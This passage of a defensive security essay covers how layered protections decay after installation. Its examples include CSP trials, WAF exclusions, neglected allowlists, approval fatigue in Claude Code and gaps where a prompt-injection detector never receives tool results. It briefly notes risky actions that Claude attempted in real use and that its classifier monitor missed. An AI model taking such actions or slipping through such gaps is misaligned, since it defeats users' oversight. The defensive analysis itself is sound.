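The source labels were the weakest layer alone, but removing them weakened the stack more than removing the input screen did. A company that chose its layers by their separate scores would have dropped the wrong one. The doubt about the full stack's results doesn't affect this ranking, because all three figures in the last column are measured from the same 11.3%.

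Attackers should get a fresh set of attempts each time a layer is removed. An attack that got past the full stack also got past every layer in it, so replaying only those attacks would make each layer look useless. A fixed collection of attacks written against weaker defenses can make a layer look better than it is.

Between such tests, an owner can record every layer's verdict on each message, even after another layer has blocked it. Boggs and colleagues did this to find out which drive-by downloads each product would have caught, and CSP's report-only mode works similarly. The records show which attacks only one layer caught and which layers caught nothing that the others missed. In LLMail-Inject, dropping the older version of TaskTracker from the four detectors would have left the detection rate at 99.8%. That version also flagged 4% of ordinary business email at the contest's cutoffs.

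## Keeping layers working after they are installed

A layer that passes every test can still fail later, because the people who run a system keep changing it. When a defense blocks something useful, someone complains, and the quickest fix is usually to add an exception. An attack that gets through may draw no complaint, so fixes tend to loosen a defense over time. Websites have left good records of how this happens.

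### Trials that don't lead to enforcement

*Complex Security Policy*, the 2020 study that found expired and misspelled domains in allowlists, tracked CSP on 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. It used headers that the Internet Archive saved with its copies of the sites' front pages. The Archive had copies of the average site for only 1,031 of the 2,557 days, so the study assumed that a policy stayed the same until the next copy. It compared 38,129 of the copies with a second archive and found differences in 1.9%.

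Of the sites, 449 tried out limits on scripts and other content in report-only mode. Of these, 233 never went on to enforce any policy, and only 130 (29%) enforced limits on content. The other 86 enforced CSP only for simpler jobs, such as moving visitors onto encrypted connections. The paper's introduction gives 251 instead of 233, but only 233 fits its detailed results.

Abandoning a trial can be sensible if the reports show that the policy would break the site. But because the site works normally during a trial, an owner can also forget that the policy blocks nothing. The same thing happens with DMARC, a setting that tells other mail systems what to do with email that forges a domain's address. Report URI found DMARC records for 398,597 sites in June 2026, and 51.4% of those records only monitored forgeries.

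GOV.UK, the British government's main website, eventually enforced its Content Security Policy. *Experimenting with Content Security Policy on GOV.UK* (2015) describes a developer's first trial, a report-only policy on a preview copy of the homepage. The policy allowed inline scripts because few browsers yet supported a way to approve them individually. According to the site's developer manual, *Content Security Policy on GOV.UK*, enforcement began in summer 2023, after "a number of years" in report-only mode. The team still exempted one application whose public pages it was about to retire.

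The reports were hard to use because browser extensions add their own scripts to pages, and browsers report those scripts as violations. GOV.UK's team filtered out the most common of these reports and expected to stop collecting reports once it enforced the policy. Report URI's *GOV.UK ran CSP in report-only for years* found that the site still collects them, and that Twitter, GitHub and Dropbox had complained of the same noise. Report URI has a commercial interest in this finding, but GOV.UK's own manual supports it.

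GOV.UK introduced its content security policy separately in about 15 applications so that a mistake would break only one of them, but this also gave the team about 15 places to check. The shared code, documented in *GovukContentSecurityPolicy*, has a single setting that returns an application to report-only mode. If someone used it during an emergency and forgot to change it back, visitors would see nothing wrong.

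### Enforcement without protection

Airbnb spent years updating a policy that protected nobody. It began a report-only trial in November 2014 and enforced a policy the following May, but switched it off after eight days. Two weeks later, it restored the policy with a setting that allowed scripts from any encrypted web address, including an attacker's. Over the next two and a half years, Airbnb changed the policy 222 times to keep its list of approved inline scripts up to date, but left that setting in place. The number of updates would have made the policy look well maintained. Airbnb settled on a limited list of sources in March 2018.

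*Complex Security Policy* counted 79 other sites that dropped CSP after using it for at least a year. Of the 63 sites it examined that had stopped restricting content, 15 had content that their last policy would have blocked. Code from another company was at least partly responsible on nine of those 15. GitHub avoided much of this trouble by moving its scripts to addresses it controlled, and by late 2015 its policy needed only one source for scripts.

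Trusted Types can also be on without protecting anyone. For *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed 13 web developers and watched them add Trusted Types to a small website that used outside code for analytics, advertising and social media. The developers had to write three filters, for HTML, scripts and script addresses. Seven produced a secure HTML filter, all using an existing library. Every HTML filter written from scratch was easy to bypass, and nobody found a safe way to filter scripts.

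The researchers gave later participants a starter policy that returned all text unchanged, so that they could turn on enforcement before writing the filters. A developer who stopped there on a real site would have the right header but no protection, and a survey of headers would not show that the filters were missing.

Most of the participants were new to Trusted Types and had less than an hour and a half, including the interview, so the study doesn't show how an experienced team would do. But it shows why a team might give up. Ten of the 13 rated Trusted Types lower after trying it, and many of their difficulties came from third-party code they couldn't rewrite. Twitter changed how its widget worked during the study.

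### How false alarms become exclusions

WAF operators usually deal with false alarms by writing exclusions, which disable a rule for the whole site or for a particular page or field. The netnea tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* uses the example of a site that publishes articles about SQL. At the strictest paranoia level, 10,000 harmless requests to the site set off more than 28,000 false alarms.

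The author first raised the blocking threshold so high that the WAF would block nothing. He then wrote exclusions for the requests with the highest scores, lowered the threshold, and repeated the process. After four rounds and about an hour's work, no false alarms remained. By then he had turned off every SQL injection rule for the text field of the site's search form, and nearly all rules against application attacks for the site's password fields.

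The reason given for the exclusion was that the site's software should handle those fields safely, which is plausible. But if the owner later replaces the search form with a badly written one, the exclusion will still be there. It may also outlast rule updates. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* tells operators not to edit the rules directly because the next update would undo their changes. Separate exclusions avoid that problem, but updates won't remove old ones either.

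An hour is probably far too low an estimate for a live site. The author had created all the traffic and knew it was harmless, but an operator has to separate false alarms from attacks. He says he once demonstrated an exclusion for a supposed false alarm in a workshop and later learned that the alarm had been a real attack.

Ponemon surveyed 595 practitioners for *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, which the security company Cequence funded. Help Net Security's *Organizations dissatisfied with WAFs ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost* (2019) reports that organizations spent an average of 45 hours a week on WAF alerts and another 16 writing rules, and that 43% used their WAF only to raise alerts, so it blocked no attacks. These are respondents' own estimates, but even a much smaller workload would be hard to keep up for years.

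Refusing to write exclusions can be worse than writing them. According to netnea, complaints from blocked customers have ended many WAF installations, while a narrow exclusion leaves the other rules working.

Exceptions can also spread beyond the pages that need them. One version of GOV.UK's shared policy allowed connections to the companies that run web chat for the tax and passport offices. Every application that used the policy unchanged allowed those connections too, even if its pages had no chat.

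### Neglected allowlists

A policy can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Of the 373 sites in *Complex Security Policy* that allowed scripts from at least one named domain, 50 (13%) at some point listed a domain that an outsider might have been able to exploit. Some of these domains had expired or had no owner, so anyone could have registered them. Others were misspelled, or pointed to private network addresses that someone on the visitor's network might control.

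The credit agency Experian, for example, had a misspelled domain in its policy for seven months. The study looked for such openings but did not look for attacks.

Only some of these problems developed over time. Nine domains expired after a site had listed them, which an owner could have discovered only by checking again later. The misspelled domains were wrong from the start, and one careful check would have caught them. Neither problem caused a visible fault. Someone would probably have corrected a misspelling that blocked a script the site needed, but a misspelled domain can stay on the list indefinitely when the correct one is there too.

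### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Users of the programming agent Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands that users are asked to approve are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that showed each of 1,053 paid testers one prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the prompt came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts.

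The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. That could explain a low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline during a session.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier instead of the user to review actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

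Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and they may not apply to every kind of danger. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Many users were already avoiding the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code. If these are also shares of active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

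Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but doesn't delete them. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a forgotten exception written months ago can take effect.

### Configuration errors in other assistants

Those figures describe a single tool used mostly for programming. They don't show how often people give an email assistant permanent permission to send messages, or how often a guardrail checks what the user types but not what the tools return, which would leave the assistant open to indirect injection.

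An owner could easily make that second mistake by copying only part of Claude Code's design. Auto mode's check on actions excludes tool results by design, so that text planted in them can't cause it to approve an action. A separate detector scans the results before Claude reads them. An owner who copied only the check on actions would have nothing to detect injections in incoming email.

This kind of gap is hard to see on a dashboard, because a detector that never receives tool results never raises an alarm about them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar fault in OpenClaw's handling of group chats by sending attacks through every channel.

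Updates can create gaps too. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode before and after Anthropic strengthened it, using attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The update was a clear improvement overall, but an owner who relied on the old version to block one of the newly missed attacks would need to know about the change.

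### Quiet and visible failures

Most layers can fail in both ways:

| Layer | Failure that people tend to notice | Failure that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | A useful script stops working | A listed domain expires, or the policy stays in report-only mode |
| WAF | Customers can't submit a form | An exclusion remains after the form has changed |
| Detector | Ordinary messages disappear from summaries | A new tool's results never reach the detector |
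| Approval prompts | Users complain about interruptions | Users approve requests without reading them |
| Limits on actions | The assistant can't finish a task | A permission granted for one task remains |

The failures in the middle column often cause those in the last one. A blocked form leads to an exclusion, and too many prompts lead to a rule that skips them. With nonces, a missing setting usually gets noticed, but owners still have to resist fixing the problem with a broad exception.

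### Why platform defaults lasted

Over ten years of crawls, Report URI found that protections large providers could switch on for their customers spread steadily, while protections each site owner had to configure and maintain spread less. Encrypted connections reached 80.3% of responding sites. Certificates, which browsers use to verify a site's identity, now last 90 days or less on 77.4% of sites, largely because providers automated their renewal.

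A platform can assign specialists to a setting, test it once, and correct it for thousands of customers at once. The owner of a small site may never return to a setting that seems to work. But comparing encryption with script policies isn't entirely fair. Encryption works much the same way on every site, while a good script policy depends on what each site runs, so a provider can't switch on the right policy for everyone.

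A weak default can spread just as widely, as phpMyAdmin's did among early CSP adopters. A default may also do little if nobody reads the information it produces. CentralCSP's *State of the Web* found that 32.0% of domains collected network error reports because their provider had turned them on, while only 2.2% collected reports of their own CSP violations.

For email assistants, a provider could supply defaults for settings that rarely differ between customers, such as scanning every tool result and blocking remote images. The company using the assistant would still have to decide who may receive its sales figures.

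### A maintenance checklist for an email assistant

1. **List every layer that only records problems.** Give each trial an owner and an end date, and decide in advance which results would justify blocking.
2. **Test every route after every change.** Send harmless test injections through email text, attachments, calendar entries and web pages. Confirm that the detector receives each one and that the later layers block the test action. Keep the old tests, since OWASP CRS (2026) gives WAF operators the same advice when they upgrade their rules.
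3. **Make exceptions narrow and temporary.** Record the reason, the person responsible and an expiry date. Before excusing a false alarm, have someone confirm that it really was false.
4. **Check allowed domains every month.** Look for misspellings, expired registrations and services that forward data, and remove any domain the assistant no longer needs.
5. **Withdraw unused permissions.** Include rules that users created by clicking "don't ask again," and any that a change of mode could bring back.
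6. **Ask for approval rarely.** Save it for actions such as sending a file to a new recipient, and show the recipient and the contents. An occasional harmless test request will reveal whether users still read the prompts.
7. **Investigate silence as well as alarms.** If a detector that used to flag ten messages a day suddenly flags none, check that it is still receiving the mail.
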